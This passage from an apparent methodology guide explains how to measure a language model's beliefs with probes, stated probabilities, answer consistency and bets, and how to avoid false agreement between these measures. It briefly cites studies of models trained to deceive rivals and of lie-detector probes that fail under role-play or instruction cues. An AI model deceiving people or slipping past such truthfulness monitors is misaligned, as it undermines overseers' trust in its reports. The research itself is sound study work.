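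Numerical answers allow the finest distinctions if the model uses the whole scale. Labels don't require the model to be so precise, but the researcher has to convert them into numbers. Ghosh and colleagues first converted each label into the percentage of answers with that label that were correct. They switched to fixed values after recognizing that this was circular, because it used the answer key to measure the model's opinion. A list of ranges can give the model hints about the answer. Smolin and Wilder's options for the probability that a patient had kidney disease ran from "Less than 5.07%" to "29.72% or higher", so a model could guess that high probabilities were rare in this task.

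In a comparison, the researcher asks the model which of two statements is more likely to be true. The model doesn't have to give a number, but its answers only rank the statements by likelihood. 100 statements make 4,950 pairs, though a sample of the pairs is usually enough to rank them. Each comparison also puts a second statement in the prompt, which the other measures don't do.

A model can follow the instructions perfectly and still provide almost no information. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, gave a readable reply at least 99% of the time but used essentially only two of the five labels, "CERTAIN" and "NO_IDEA". Researchers should therefore check the spread of the replies before using them. They should also expect the figures to change with the wording, sometimes by a lot.

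The biggest choice is whether the model reasons in writing before it gives the probability. Smolin and Wilder asked for reasoning every time, which is sensible when the model has to weigh a patient's age, weight and medical history. But the probability then depends partly on which reasoning the model happened to produce. For two models, they sampled five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases, then asked for the probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

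A single number that the model gives after reasoning is a noisy measure of what it would say in general, so it's better to average the numbers from several separate pieces of reasoning. When the number will be compared with a probe that reads the end of the statement, the researcher should also collect it without reasoning, because the probe can't reflect conclusions that the model reaches only later.

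### Answer consistency

For answer consistency, the researcher asks a yes-or-no question about the statement in several wordings and asks about its denial just as often. If *y*⁺ is the share of "yes" answers for the statement and *y*⁻ is the share of "yes" answers for its denial, the signed share is

*s* = (*y*⁺ + 1 − *y*⁻)/2

*s* is 1 when every answer supports the statement and 0 when every answer opposes it. In the Oslo example, the model answered "yes" to seven of ten wordings of the statement. If it also says "yes" to one of ten wordings of the denial, *s* is (0.7 + 0.9)/2 = 0.8. If it says "yes" to six of them, *s* is (0.7 + 0.4)/2 = 0.55, and the seven original answers look like much weaker evidence of a belief. The researcher should also record the average of *y*⁺ and *y*⁻, which measures the model's general tendency to say "yes".

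A model's answers can be stable simply because it tends to give the same answer to every question. Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, about 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid. It answered "YES" every time, and when they negated the question it still gave few "NO" answers. By the usual definition its answers were perfectly consistent. Its signed share, however, would be close to 0.5 for most statements, as it should be, because its answers favoured neither the statement nor its negation.

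The activations still held a good deal of information about which conclusions were valid, since a probe separated valid from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964. The model's logits, the scores it gives every possible token before writing one, also held this information. The difference between the logits for "YES" and "NO" separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.887. This difference was always positive, so the model always wrote "YES", but it was usually larger for valid conclusions. Adding four worked examples to the prompt lowered this difference, and accuracy rose from 50% to about 82%.

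Researchers with access to logits should record this margin, because it can vary even when the answers don't. It should also be easier to relate to a degree of belief than a count of ten answers is. But it depends on the wording of the options. When Villuri and colleagues asked for "A" or "B" instead of words such as "yes" and "no", the margin for Qwen3 4B in one arrangement had an AUROC of 0.03, which is almost perfectly backwards. Option order also matters. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites an experiment by Ding in which rearranging multiple-choice options cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%, showing that much of the apparent agreement had been a preference for a position on the list.

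The share of "yes" answers also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its tokens. If the model answers "yes" 70% of the time at temperature 1, the odds are 7 to 3. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 49 to 9, so the model answers "yes" about 84% of the time. At temperature 0 it always answers "yes", though its beliefs are the same at all three temperatures. Smolin and Wilder sampled at temperature 1 and Ghosh and colleagues at 0.8, so shares from the two studies are not directly comparable. Each study should keep the temperature fixed and high enough for the answers to vary.

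When a question has many possible answers, researchers often use semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers and group those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model judges. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, the simple version of semantic entropy is

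*SE* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

Suppose a researcher asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times. The model answers Canberra seven times in various phrasings, Sydney twice and Melbourne once. The semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30. Grouping the answers by meaning greatly affects the result. If the model phrased the Canberra answer in four ways, used three times, twice, once and once, counting each phrasing as a separate answer would raise the entropy from 0.80 to about 1.70.

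Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning, predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning. But the grouping sometimes fails. One model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The method put these answers in different groups and wrongly classed the model as uncertain.

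Semantic entropy detects only arbitrary errors, as Farquhar and colleagues emphasize. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the entropy is 0. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected errors that a model repeated in all of 15 further samples. With Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 for telling these errors from correct answers, against 0.88 for other errors. Larger models made fewer of the other errors, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similarly weak AUROC of 0.58 on questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions.

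These results are evidence against semantic entropy as a detector of mistakes, but much weaker evidence against it as a measure of belief, because a model that firmly believes something false should repeat it. A model that repeats an error out of habit would look the same. Repeated errors are among the most useful items for comparing measures, since a probe or a bet may show whether the cause is belief or habit. Tan and colleagues also found that Llama 3.1 70B kept repeating the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B kept repeating one. Most of these errors are therefore probably not just popular misconceptions that every model picks up, so a sceptic can't easily dismiss agreement between measures on them as an effect of common training text.

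Reasoning makes agreement harder to interpret. Althoubi used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without written reasoning, so the weights were the same in both cases. On a set of mathematics problems, when the 8B model got the same problem wrong twice, its two answers matched 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% with it. Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning in all ten comparisons. If a researcher lets the model reason about some statements and not others, part of the difference in consistency between the two groups will come from the reasoning.

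### Bets

The betting threshold of 1/(*r* + 1) follows from the expected value of a bet that wins *r* points or loses 1, which is

*pr* − (1 − *p*) = *p*(*r* + 1) − 1

where *p* is the model's degree of belief. The threshold is the value of *p* at which this is zero. One bet shows only whether *p* is above or below the threshold, so researchers need several to place it within a range. Smolin and Wilder used prizes of 2, 4, 9 and 19 points.

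| Prize *r* | Threshold with equal weights | Threshold if losses count double | Threshold if losses count triple | Bet on the denial pays below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 33.3% | 42.9% | 80.0% |
| 9 | 10.0% | 18.2% | 25.0% | 90.0% |
| 19 | 5.0% | 9.5% | 13.6% | 95.0% |

The middle columns show how much the inferred degree of belief depends on the model's unknown preferences. They use the formula λ/(*r* + λ), which follows from the previous section's rule for a model that weighs losses λ times as heavily as gains. Suppose a model accepts a bet with a prize of 4 points but declines one with a prize of 2. If it weighs losses and gains equally, its degree of belief lies between 20% and 33.3%. If losses count triple, the same two choices put it between 42.9% and 60%, a range that doesn't overlap with the first.

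Even without this problem, the four bets would cover only the lower part of the scale. A model that weighs gains and losses equally should accept all four for any statement it considers more than one-third likely, so they can't distinguish a 40% degree of belief from a 99% one. That suited Smolin and Wilder's kidney patients, about 18% of whom had the disease, but it would not suit a list of ordinary true and false statements. The researcher can fix this by offering the same bets on the denial, which should be attractive when the degree of belief in the statement is below the figure in the last column. The eight bets still leave a gap between 33.3% and 66.7%, which includes the 60% for Oslo. A prize of 1 point adds a threshold at 50%, and a prize of 1.5 points adds thresholds at 40% and 60%.

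A simple score is the number of accepted bets on the statement plus the number of declined bets on its denial. If the model's preferences are fixed, this score never falls as its degree of belief rises. The choices also show whether the model is consistent. A model that accepts a bet with a prize of 4 points but declines the same bet with a prize of 9 has turned down the better bet, which suggests noise, a misunderstanding, or perhaps that it took the large prize as a hint that the statement is false.

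Some prompts reduce the influence of the model's preferences. Smolin and Wilder also told models to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least 10%, or said that missing a case was nine times as bad as an unnecessary test. For a decision-maker who only weighs expected losses, both are equivalent to the bet with a prize of 9 points. The first version states the threshold, so attitudes to risk should matter less, but the answer then depends on whether the model follows the instruction as well as on what it believes. Small changes in wording can also affect the answer. Smolin and Wilder's betting prompt asked whether the model "would recommend" accepting, so a refusal might reflect caution on a user's behalf.

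It also helps to check that the model understands bets. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) started with a fair coin and a market that put the probability of heads at 25%. Each model had $100 and chose how much to bet and on which side. Because heads is underpriced, a model maximizing its expected winnings should bet the whole $100 on heads. A model maximizing the expected logarithm of its wealth, which makes large losses especially bad, should bet a fraction (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) of its money on an underpriced outcome, where *p* is the model's probability for that outcome and *m* is the market's. For the coin, that is one-third, or about $33. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every version of the problem right, while Gemma 2 9B once bet everything on tails. Odd bets from Gemma on harder questions would therefore be weak evidence about its beliefs.

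A researcher could use the same idea to estimate a model's preferences. Suppose the researcher tells the model how many of the 100 balls in a bag are red, and offers a bet that wins 2 points if a random ball is red and loses 1 point otherwise. If the model accepts only when at least 60 balls are red, it needs odds of 1.5, and λ is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The researcher can then use the "triple" column of the table for that model's other bets. This assumes that the model treats known chances and its own uncertainty the same way, though people often don't.

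### Converting confidence in an answer into degree of belief

Ghosh and colleagues also let their models either answer a question or pass. A correct answer won 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and a pass scored 0. If *c* is the model's confidence in its answer, answering gains *c* − 2(1 − *c*) points on average, which is positive when *c* is above two-thirds. This is a bet with a known threshold, but on the model's own answer. The researcher has to convert it before putting it in the same table of correlations as a bet on whether Oslo lies further north than Stockholm.

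Suppose a model has a definite degree of belief in each of four statements, always gives the likelier answer, and reports its confidence perfectly.

| Degree of belief in the statement | Answer to "Is it true?" | Confidence in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | No | 0.95 |
| 0.35 | No | 0.65 |
| 0.65 | Yes | 0.65 |
| 0.95 | Yes | 0.95 |

The correlation between the first and last columns is exactly zero, although both come from the same beliefs without any error. A researcher who correlated them would conclude that confidence is unrelated to belief. The correlation is 1 for the two statements the model accepts and −1 for the two it rejects. The correlation for the whole list therefore depends largely on how many statements the model accepts, which the researcher controls by choosing the list.

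For yes-or-no questions, the degree of belief is *c* after a "yes" and 1 − *c* after a "no", as in the Oslo example. Applying this conversion to the table recovers the first column and gives a correlation of 1.

Conversion can also create agreement. Suppose a model reports random confidence levels between 50% and 100%. After conversion, every statement it accepts gets a number above 0.5 and every statement it rejects gets one below 0.5. These numbers will correlate strongly with answer consistency, because both depend on the same yes-or-no answers. To find out whether the confidence levels add information beyond those answers, the researcher should also compute the correlation separately for accepted and rejected statements.

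Answers to open questions can only be partly converted into degrees of belief in particular statements. If a model says that the capital of Australia is Canberra and is 80% confident, its degree of belief in "The capital of Australia is Canberra" is 0.8, but its degree of belief in "The capital of Australia is Sydney" could be anything up to 0.2. Semantic entropy is even less specific, since seven answers of Sydney, two of Canberra and one of Melbourne would give the same 0.80 as the original example. To measure belief in a particular statement, the researcher should use the share of answers that agree with it, which for Canberra is 0.7 in the original example and 0.2 in the reversed one.

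Probes need the same care. Poulis and colleagues train theirs to predict whether a statement in the prompt is true, while Tan and colleagues train theirs to predict whether the model's own answer is correct. Published work often calls both truthfulness probes, but only the first kind can be compared directly with degree of belief.

### The same statement and context, in separate conversations

The measures need to use the same surrounding text as well as the same statement. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on bare statements and on the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts about cities, the two sets of probe weights pointed in almost unrelated directions, and at some layers a probe trained on bare statements did much worse when the question was present. Different versions of the question gave similar probes, so including a request for an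 assessment mattered more than which version was used.

Earlier conversation can have a larger effect. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers. When they told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it some reversed answers, the probe's scores reversed too. They then retrained the probe with opposite-day examples so that it would ignore this kind of role-play, and replayed a conversation about whether the model was conscious. The scores for basic science questions hardly changed, but the scores for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" reversed. A stated probability from the start of such a conversation could therefore completely disagree with a probe score from the end, even if neither is a bad measure. *Truth-value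 judgment in language models* (2024) found that even sentences with no bearing on a statement had a sizeable effect on its probe score.

The easiest solution is to start every prompt with the statement and add the question afterwards. Because the model processes text from left to right, its activations up to the end of the statement are then the same whichever question follows. An aligned set of prompts for the Oslo example could look like this:

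| Measure | What follows "Oslo lies further north than Stockholm." | Number recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Nothing | Probe score at the final full stop |
| Stated probability | A request for the probability that the statement is true | The number given |
| Answer consistency | A yes-or-no question in ten wordings, repeated for the denial | Signed share *s* |
| Bets | One bet at a time, on the statement or its denial | Bets accepted on the statement plus bets declined on the denial |

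A drawback of reading activations at the full stop is that the model has not yet been asked to judge the statement and may not yet have computed an answer. The researcher can therefore also train a separate probe on the activations at the last token of each question, just before the model replies. Recording should stop at that token. An early version of Ghosh and colleagues' program kept recording while the model was writing, so the activations contained information about the answer that the probe was supposed to predict.

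Each question should go into a new conversation. If the model has just written that the probability is 60%, it can use that number to work out which bets to accept, and the two measures will agree because one was derived from the other. Pal and colleagues avoided this by asking for bets separately, but their betting prompts included a market price that their confidence prompts did not. A model could reasonably move its estimate part of the way towards that price. This would make its best bet smaller but would not change the bet's direction, because the estimate would still be on the same side of the price. The size of a bet in such a study is therefore harder to interpret than its direction.

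The same rule applies to the analysis. Smolin and Wilder's statistical model uses the stated number to set the scale for the hidden degree of belief, and estimates each betting threshold on that scale. This is reasonable for predicting one response from others. But testing whether bets and stated probabilities agree in size, and not just in order, requires a betting score that doesn't depend on the stated numbers.

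Separate conversations measure what the model tends to believe across many starts. To measure what it believes after a particular piece of reasoning, the researcher should copy the conversation right after that reasoning and ask each question in a separate copy. Smolin and Wilder did this with 20 pieces of reasoning for each case. Answers from copies with the same reasoning generally predicted one another better than answers from copies with different reasoning about the same case, sometimes by a wide margin.

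## Choosing statements and rival traits that could expose false agreement

Two measures can agree about every statement on a list without reflecting the same underlying belief, even if they use the same wording and context. Both might instead track whether a statement is true, how it is phrased, or how many people believe it. These explanations are hard to tell apart on most ready-made lists, because the true statements are also the ones that people believe and that read most naturally. Researchers therefore need statements for which the explanations predict different results, and they need to measure truth, phrasing and popularity as well as belief.

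### Agreement that comes from accuracy

Suppose a probe and a model's bets each sort 1,000 statements into true and false. Half the statements are true, each measure is right about 80% of either kind, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right about 640 statements (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong about 40 (0.2 × 0.2), so they will agree on 68% of the list. For accuracies *a* and *b*,

agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

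correlation = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1)

The second formula assumes a balanced list and measures that do equally well on true and false statements. Here it gives a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 without any shared belief, close to the .40 between Mayo's two measures of effort. More accurate measures make the problem worse. If both are right 95% of the time, they agree on 90.5% of items by accuracy alone, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out in a comparison of people with image-recognition models. Their correlation would be .81, which most researchers would consider high.

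Conditioning on whether a statement is true removes this kind of agreement. The probe labels 400 of the 500 true statements "true", and the model bets on 320 of those 400, or 80%. The model also bets on 80 of the 100 true statements that the probe labels "false", which is again 80%. The probe's label doesn't help predict the bet, so the correlation among the true statements is zero. It is also zero among the false statements.

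Pooling different groups can create a relationship or hide one. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) examined statistics of a model's activations in several African languages. One statistic's correlation with the outcome was .296 across all languages but only .061 after controlling for language. Another's went from −.009 to −.127 with the same control.

For measures that give a simple verdict, a convenient summary is error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced to compare neural networks with people:

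κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is the rate of agreement that accuracy alone would produce. If the two measures in the example agreed on 80% of the statements instead of 68%, κ would be 0.12/0.32, or 0.375. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, show that for equally accurate measures, κ is the share of verdicts that one measure would have to copy from the other if it reached the rest independently.

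κ is harder to interpret when the accuracies differ. If the probe is right 95% of the time and the bets 70%, they can agree on at most 75% of the statements, and κ can't exceed 0.22. It is also imprecise. In Klein and colleagues' simulations, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) adapts κ to use probabilities instead of verdicts, which avoids throwing away the difference between a slight lean and near certainty.

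### Statements the model gets wrong

Once the researcher conditions on whether each statement is true, the remaining evidence of agreement between measures comes from the model's mistakes and hesitations. The most useful statements are those the model gets wrong, because a measure of belief and a measure of the facts should give opposite results on them, as with the model that had mistakenly learned that Stockholm lies further north than Oslo. On a balanced list of such statements, measures that reflect steady beliefs will correlate positively with one another and negatively with the truth.

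Capable models make few mistakes about common facts, so the researcher has to search for statements they get wrong. It is better to find these with a separate screening question than with the model's stated probabilities. Selecting statements for which the stated probability was wrong would pick up that measure's chance errors, and the other measures would then seem to disagree with it. For screening, the researcher can ask a question such as "Which lies further north, Oslo or Stockholm?" several times in fresh conversations, keep the statements on which the model is repeatedly wrong, and leave those answers out of the later analysis. This still slightly favours answer consistency, which also relies on short answers to questions.

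Many datasets leave out these cases. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) sampled five answers to each question and discarded the questions that the model got wrong. That suited their aim, which was to test whether lie detectors recover knowledge that the model demonstrably has. A study of whether measures of belief agree should keep those questions.

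### Three traits, each measured four ways

A rival explanation is easier to rule out if the researcher measures it. A measure could easily mix up the traits "this is true", "most people say this is true" and "this user thinks it is true". The four methods can measure each of these traits.

| Method | This is true | Most people say this is true | This user thinks it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Train on the facts | Train on the majority answer in a survey | Train on the opinion given to the user |
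| Stated probability | "How likely is the statement to be true?" | "How likely is it that most adults would say the statement is true?" | "How likely is it that this user thinks the statement is true?" |
| Answer consistency | "Is it true?" in ten wordings, repeated for the denial | "Would most adults say it is true?" in ten wordings, repeated for the denial | "Does this user think it is true?" in ten wordings, repeated for the denial |
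| Bets | Win if a reference work confirms the statement | Win if most adults in a survey say it is true | Win if the user, when asked, says it is true |

The twelve measures produce 66 correlations. Eighteen are between different measures of the same trait and should be high. Twelve are between different traits measured the same way, and a habit such as general caution about bets would show up in these. The other 36 are between measures that share neither trait nor method.

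This works only if the traits differ across the list. Suppose that people believe 90% of the true statements on an ordinary list and reject 90% of the false ones. A perfect measure of popular opinion would then be 90% accurate about the truth, and nobody would notice that it measured the wrong thing. In a fully crossed design, every combination of the three traits is equally common, so the same measure would be right only half the time. Comparisons of latitude make good examples:

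| | Most people say yes | Most people say no |
|---|---|---|
| True | Oslo lies further north than Rome | Rome lies further north than New York |
| False | New York lies further north than Rome | Rome lies further north than Oslo |

New York has colder winters than Rome, so many people probably think it is further north, though a researcher would need a survey to confirm this. The survey should allow only "yes" and "no", because with more options neither answer may get a majority. Swapping the cities in the true statement "Rome is further north than New York" makes it false but keeps the same words, so a classifier that only counts words can't tell the two versions apart.

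Common misconceptions belong on the list because they separate truth from popularity. A well-informed model should give "New York lies further north than Rome" a low probability of being true and a high probability of being what most people say. If the model believes the misconception too, both probabilities will be high, so the list needs some misconceptions that the model rejects and some that it believes. *TruthEval* (2024) is a possible source. Its 885 statements include misconceptions, as well as false conspiracy theories that most people reject.

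That contrast holds truth fixed while popularity varies. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used the same idea for historical characters. For Darwin, they wrote false statements that he would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and false statements on matching topics that he would have rejected. A difference in probe scores between the two sets can't come from present-day truth, since all the statements are false. (Prompting a model to play such characters changed what it said far more than what the probes detected.)

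The user's opinion is the easiest trait to separate, because the researcher can assign it at random. Each prompt could begin with a remark from the user, such as "I'd have guessed New York was further up the map than Rome". The remark has to come before the statement so that the activations at the end of the statement can reflect it. It should use different words from the statement, so that the probe can't succeed by detecting repetition. The remarks should also vary in strength, so that the model isn't always certain what the user thinks. A model might reasonably treat the user's opinion as evidence about the facts, but adding that the user hasn't looked it up would reduce this effect.

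Some truth probes respond to what somebody in the prompt believes. In one of von Klinski and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt described a character who privately held a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 is 13, but did not tell the model to express it. A probe trained on plain true and false statements separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.621. Training on the same statements in a chat format raised this to 0.791, and three probes trained on other data scored 1.000.

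The statements used for training must separate the traits too. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrated this with a game in which a model knows a secret digit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true digit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. With a version of Gemma 2 9B that always deceived rivals, such a probe had a final-layer AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in rival conversations. A probe tracking the required answer would score this low even if the model still represented the truth, so the score doesn't show that the model had stopped representing it. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. They also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement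 came from separating the two labels.

### Plausibility and difficulty as further rivals

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) used text plausibility, the probability a language model assigns to a sequence of words, as a proxy for how familiar models were with different kinds of statement. True statements were the most familiar on average, followed by false statements, statements about fictional things, and statements about invented names. A probe for familiarity would therefore do quite well on an ordinary truth test.

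The evidence that truth probes track plausibility rather than truth is mixed. In another of von Klinski and colleagues' tests, the prompt contained examples that rewarded false answers, which made the false answer to the next question more likely than the true one. The two probes trained on plain facts still scored 0.982 and 1.000. But a probe trained by contrasting honest with dishonest instructions scored 0.399, so it ranked false answers above true ones more often than not.

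Plausibility had a larger effect in Villuri and colleagues' logic task, where, as described in the previous section, their probe kept much of its success without the premises. The size of this effect depended heavily on how they made the false conclusions. When they negated the true conclusion, a probe without the premises still had an AUROC of 0.933, presumably because the negated sentences sounded odd. When they instead swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, the AUROC was only 0.592 without the premises, compared with 0.915 with them.

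They also built a task with no plausibility cues. An ant walks around a grid, and the model judges a statement about where it ends up. Every false endpoint is the true endpoint of some other walk, so nothing in the statement alone indicates whether it is true, and a probe given only the statement scored exactly 0.500. Swapping "Rome" and "New York" in statements about latitude works similarly, although the false version may still sound more natural if it is a popular misconception.

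When rewording the statements can't remove a difference in plausibility, the researcher can record each statement's plausibility and control for it. The plausibility scores should come from a different model. The tested model may give "Paris is in France" a high score because it has learned that Paris is in France, so controlling for its own scores could remove part of the belief being measured.

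Whether an answer follows instructions can be a stronger rival trait than plausibility. Von Klinski and colleagues asked for sums in square brackets, then offered the correct answer in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones. All but one of the probes from earlier work had AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39, meaning they usually scored the wrong answer higher. A probe trained with added examples whose prompts required a false answer scored 1.000 on this test and the other two. Passing every known test still doesn't prove that a probe tracks truth. On Gemma 4 31B, an earlier probe had near-perfect scores on all three tests but scored 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same role-play prompt.

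Question difficulty can create agreement even after the researcher conditions on the truth. Suppose the two measures that are each 80% accurate are always right about the easy half of the list and right 60% of the time about the hard half, where their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on all the easy statements and 52% of the hard ones, or 76% overall. κ and the correlation within the true statements are then both 0.25, although the measures share nothing except a list of easy and hard statements.

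Activations carry information about difficulty. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) trained linear probes to predict difficulty scores for mathematics problems. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used a model's activations from before it began writing to predict whether it would answer correctly. Such predictions may not require access to the model's own state. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B were given only the questions, and each predicted the other's successes about as well as its own. Villuri and colleagues found that four simple features of a logic problem, including its length and number of premises, predicted correct answers better than any probe of the activations before the answer.

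These results concern a model's confidence in its own answer, which difficulty affects most directly. A degree of belief in a statement also leans towards true or false, and difficulty should pull it towards 0.5 from either side. Comparing cases of equal difficulty is a good control. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), features of the question predicted correct answers about as well as the activations did across different questions, but the activations still carried some signal between two answers to the same question. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) suggests using another model's activations for the same question as a baseline, since they reflect the question but not the tested model's private state.

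The researcher can also estimate difficulty from how many other models get each statement wrong, but adjusting for this estimate can remove too much of the agreement. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, studied why 72 language models so often gave the same answers to 14,042 questions. Adjusting for difficulty removed most of the excess agreement and turned some correlations slightly negative. But when they estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models no longer seemed related, because the analysis treated their shared mistakes as evidence that the questions were hard. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

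For a study of belief, this means choosing the controls in advance and estimating difficulty from a varied set of models that excludes the tested one. Even then, the difficulty estimates will partly reflect misconceptions that all the models share. Reporting the correlations both with and without the control is sensible, because those with it will probably understate the agreement that comes from belief and those without it will probably overstate it.

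### Errors that two measures share

The study itself can also introduce errors that two measures share. This can happen when they share labels, since a probe trained on the model's own answers will learn to reproduce the mistakes in them. Automatic labels can also introduce patterns of their own. Villuri and colleagues found that labelling answers by keywords made probes look successful because the labels partly depended on how the answers were written. Careful relabelling cut the share of answers counted as correct from 15.7% to 5.5% and changed which predictors worked. Researchers can check for these problems by relabelling a sample from an independent source, retraining the probe, and testing whether it still agrees with the other measures.

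Shared reasoning text is another cause of false agreement. If a model miscalculates a latitude and then uses the result both to state a probability and to accept a bet, both answers will reflect the mistake. The researcher can compute the correlation between the answers twice, once when both follow the same reasoning and once when each follows separately generated reasoning. If the correlation is much lower in the second case, much of the agreement depended on the particular reasoning the model wrote.

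Prompt versions can have the same effect without anyone noticing. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked several copies of a model to estimate unfamiliar quantities. With each question's average subtracted, the errors of two copies of one model correlated at up to .65, because copies in the same run had received the same version of the prompt. When the analysis controlled for the run, the correlations were close to zero for every model. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning prompt versions separately for each measure.

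When measures share an output format, a single response bias can affect several of them. If "A" means "true" in one prompt and "accept the bet" in another, a model biased toward the letter A will appear consistent. Jayabahu drew a new pair of letters for every trial and randomly decided which meant 0 and which meant 1, so a fixed preference for a letter couldn't be mistaken for knowledge of the digit. Researchers who use random codes should first test them on easy statements, because some models have trouble with arbitrary letters.

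If the tested model writes the rewordings, it may subtly change them into statements that are easier or more natural for it. A different model may also give all ten versions the same style. To check for these problems, researchers can get a second set from a person or from fixed rules and compare the results. When Villuri and colleagues did this for their false conclusions, adding 503 generated by simple rules without a language model, their probe's AUROC barely changed, from 0.964 to 0.968.

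### Statements or models as the unit of analysis

A study of a model's beliefs should correlate measures across statements, within one model at a time. Correlating average scores across models tests only whether models that score higher on one measure also score higher on another. Suppose three models state average probabilities of 50%, 70% and 90%, and accept 50%, 70% and 90% of the bets. The correlation across models is perfect, but each model might choose which bets to accept at random, so that its stated probabilities and bets have zero correlation across statements.

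Statisticians call this mistake the ecological fallacy. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) traces it to the sociologist William Robinson, who found in 1950 that American states with more immigrants had higher literacy, although immigrants were less likely to be literate. Immigrants tended to settle in states where literacy was already high.

Models are suitable cases for studying how models differ. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used 25 models this way to test a personality questionnaire. But 25 is a small sample. A correlation of .40 across 25 independent cases has a 95% confidence interval from about .01 to .69, and models are not independent. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.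 According to *GYROval* (2026), with 11 to 20 models, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gives one 8% to 12% of the time.

Repeated answers don't count as extra cases either. If a model answers ten times about each of 1,000 statements, and answers about the same statement correlate at 0.5, the 10,000 answers carry only as much information as 10,000/(1 + 0.5 × 9), or about 1,800, independent ones. The researcher should average the answers for each statement before computing correlations. Mirrored statements, such as the two about Rome and New York, are also related, so a researcher who resamples statements to compute a confidence interval should keep each pair together.

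A researcher who wants to generalise beyond one model can repeat the whole analysis in several models and report each result. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's criteria to simulated personalities separately within 20 combinations of model and prompting strategy, and 68% of the 360 tests met all the criteria. Because models share many errors, the same result in five models is weaker evidence than five independent confirmations, especially if the models come from the same company.

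## Checking reliability and computing the matrix

Noise in one measure lowers all its correlations with the others, so the researcher should estimate each measure's reliability before computing the rest of the matrix.

### How noise lowers a correlation

The attenuation formula gives the size of this effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

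The true correlation is the one that noise-free versions of both measures would show. If stated probabilities have a reliability of 0.85 and bets have one of 0.70, the square root of their product is 0.77, so the two measures would correlate at only 0.77 even if both reflected exactly the same belief. The ceiling can be much lower. Ghosh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.13 between numerical and verbal confidence. If that is the reliability of each version, neither could correlate above √0.13, or 0.36, with a perfect measure of the same confidence.

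To estimate reliability, the researcher needs at least two equivalent versions of each measure. For stated probabilities and bets, these can be different wordings of the request. For a probe, they can be rewordings of the statement, or two probes trained on separate sets of statements. With ten wordings, the researcher can average the scores from five of them, average the other five, and correlate the two averages across statements. If *r* is the reliability of one version, the reliability of an average of *k* versions is

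*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

A correlation of 0.70 between the two halves therefore implies a reliability of 1.4/1.7, or 0.82, for all ten wordings. This calculation isn't possible for many existing studies because most benchmarks of stated confidence use only one prompt wording, as Ghosh and colleagues point out.

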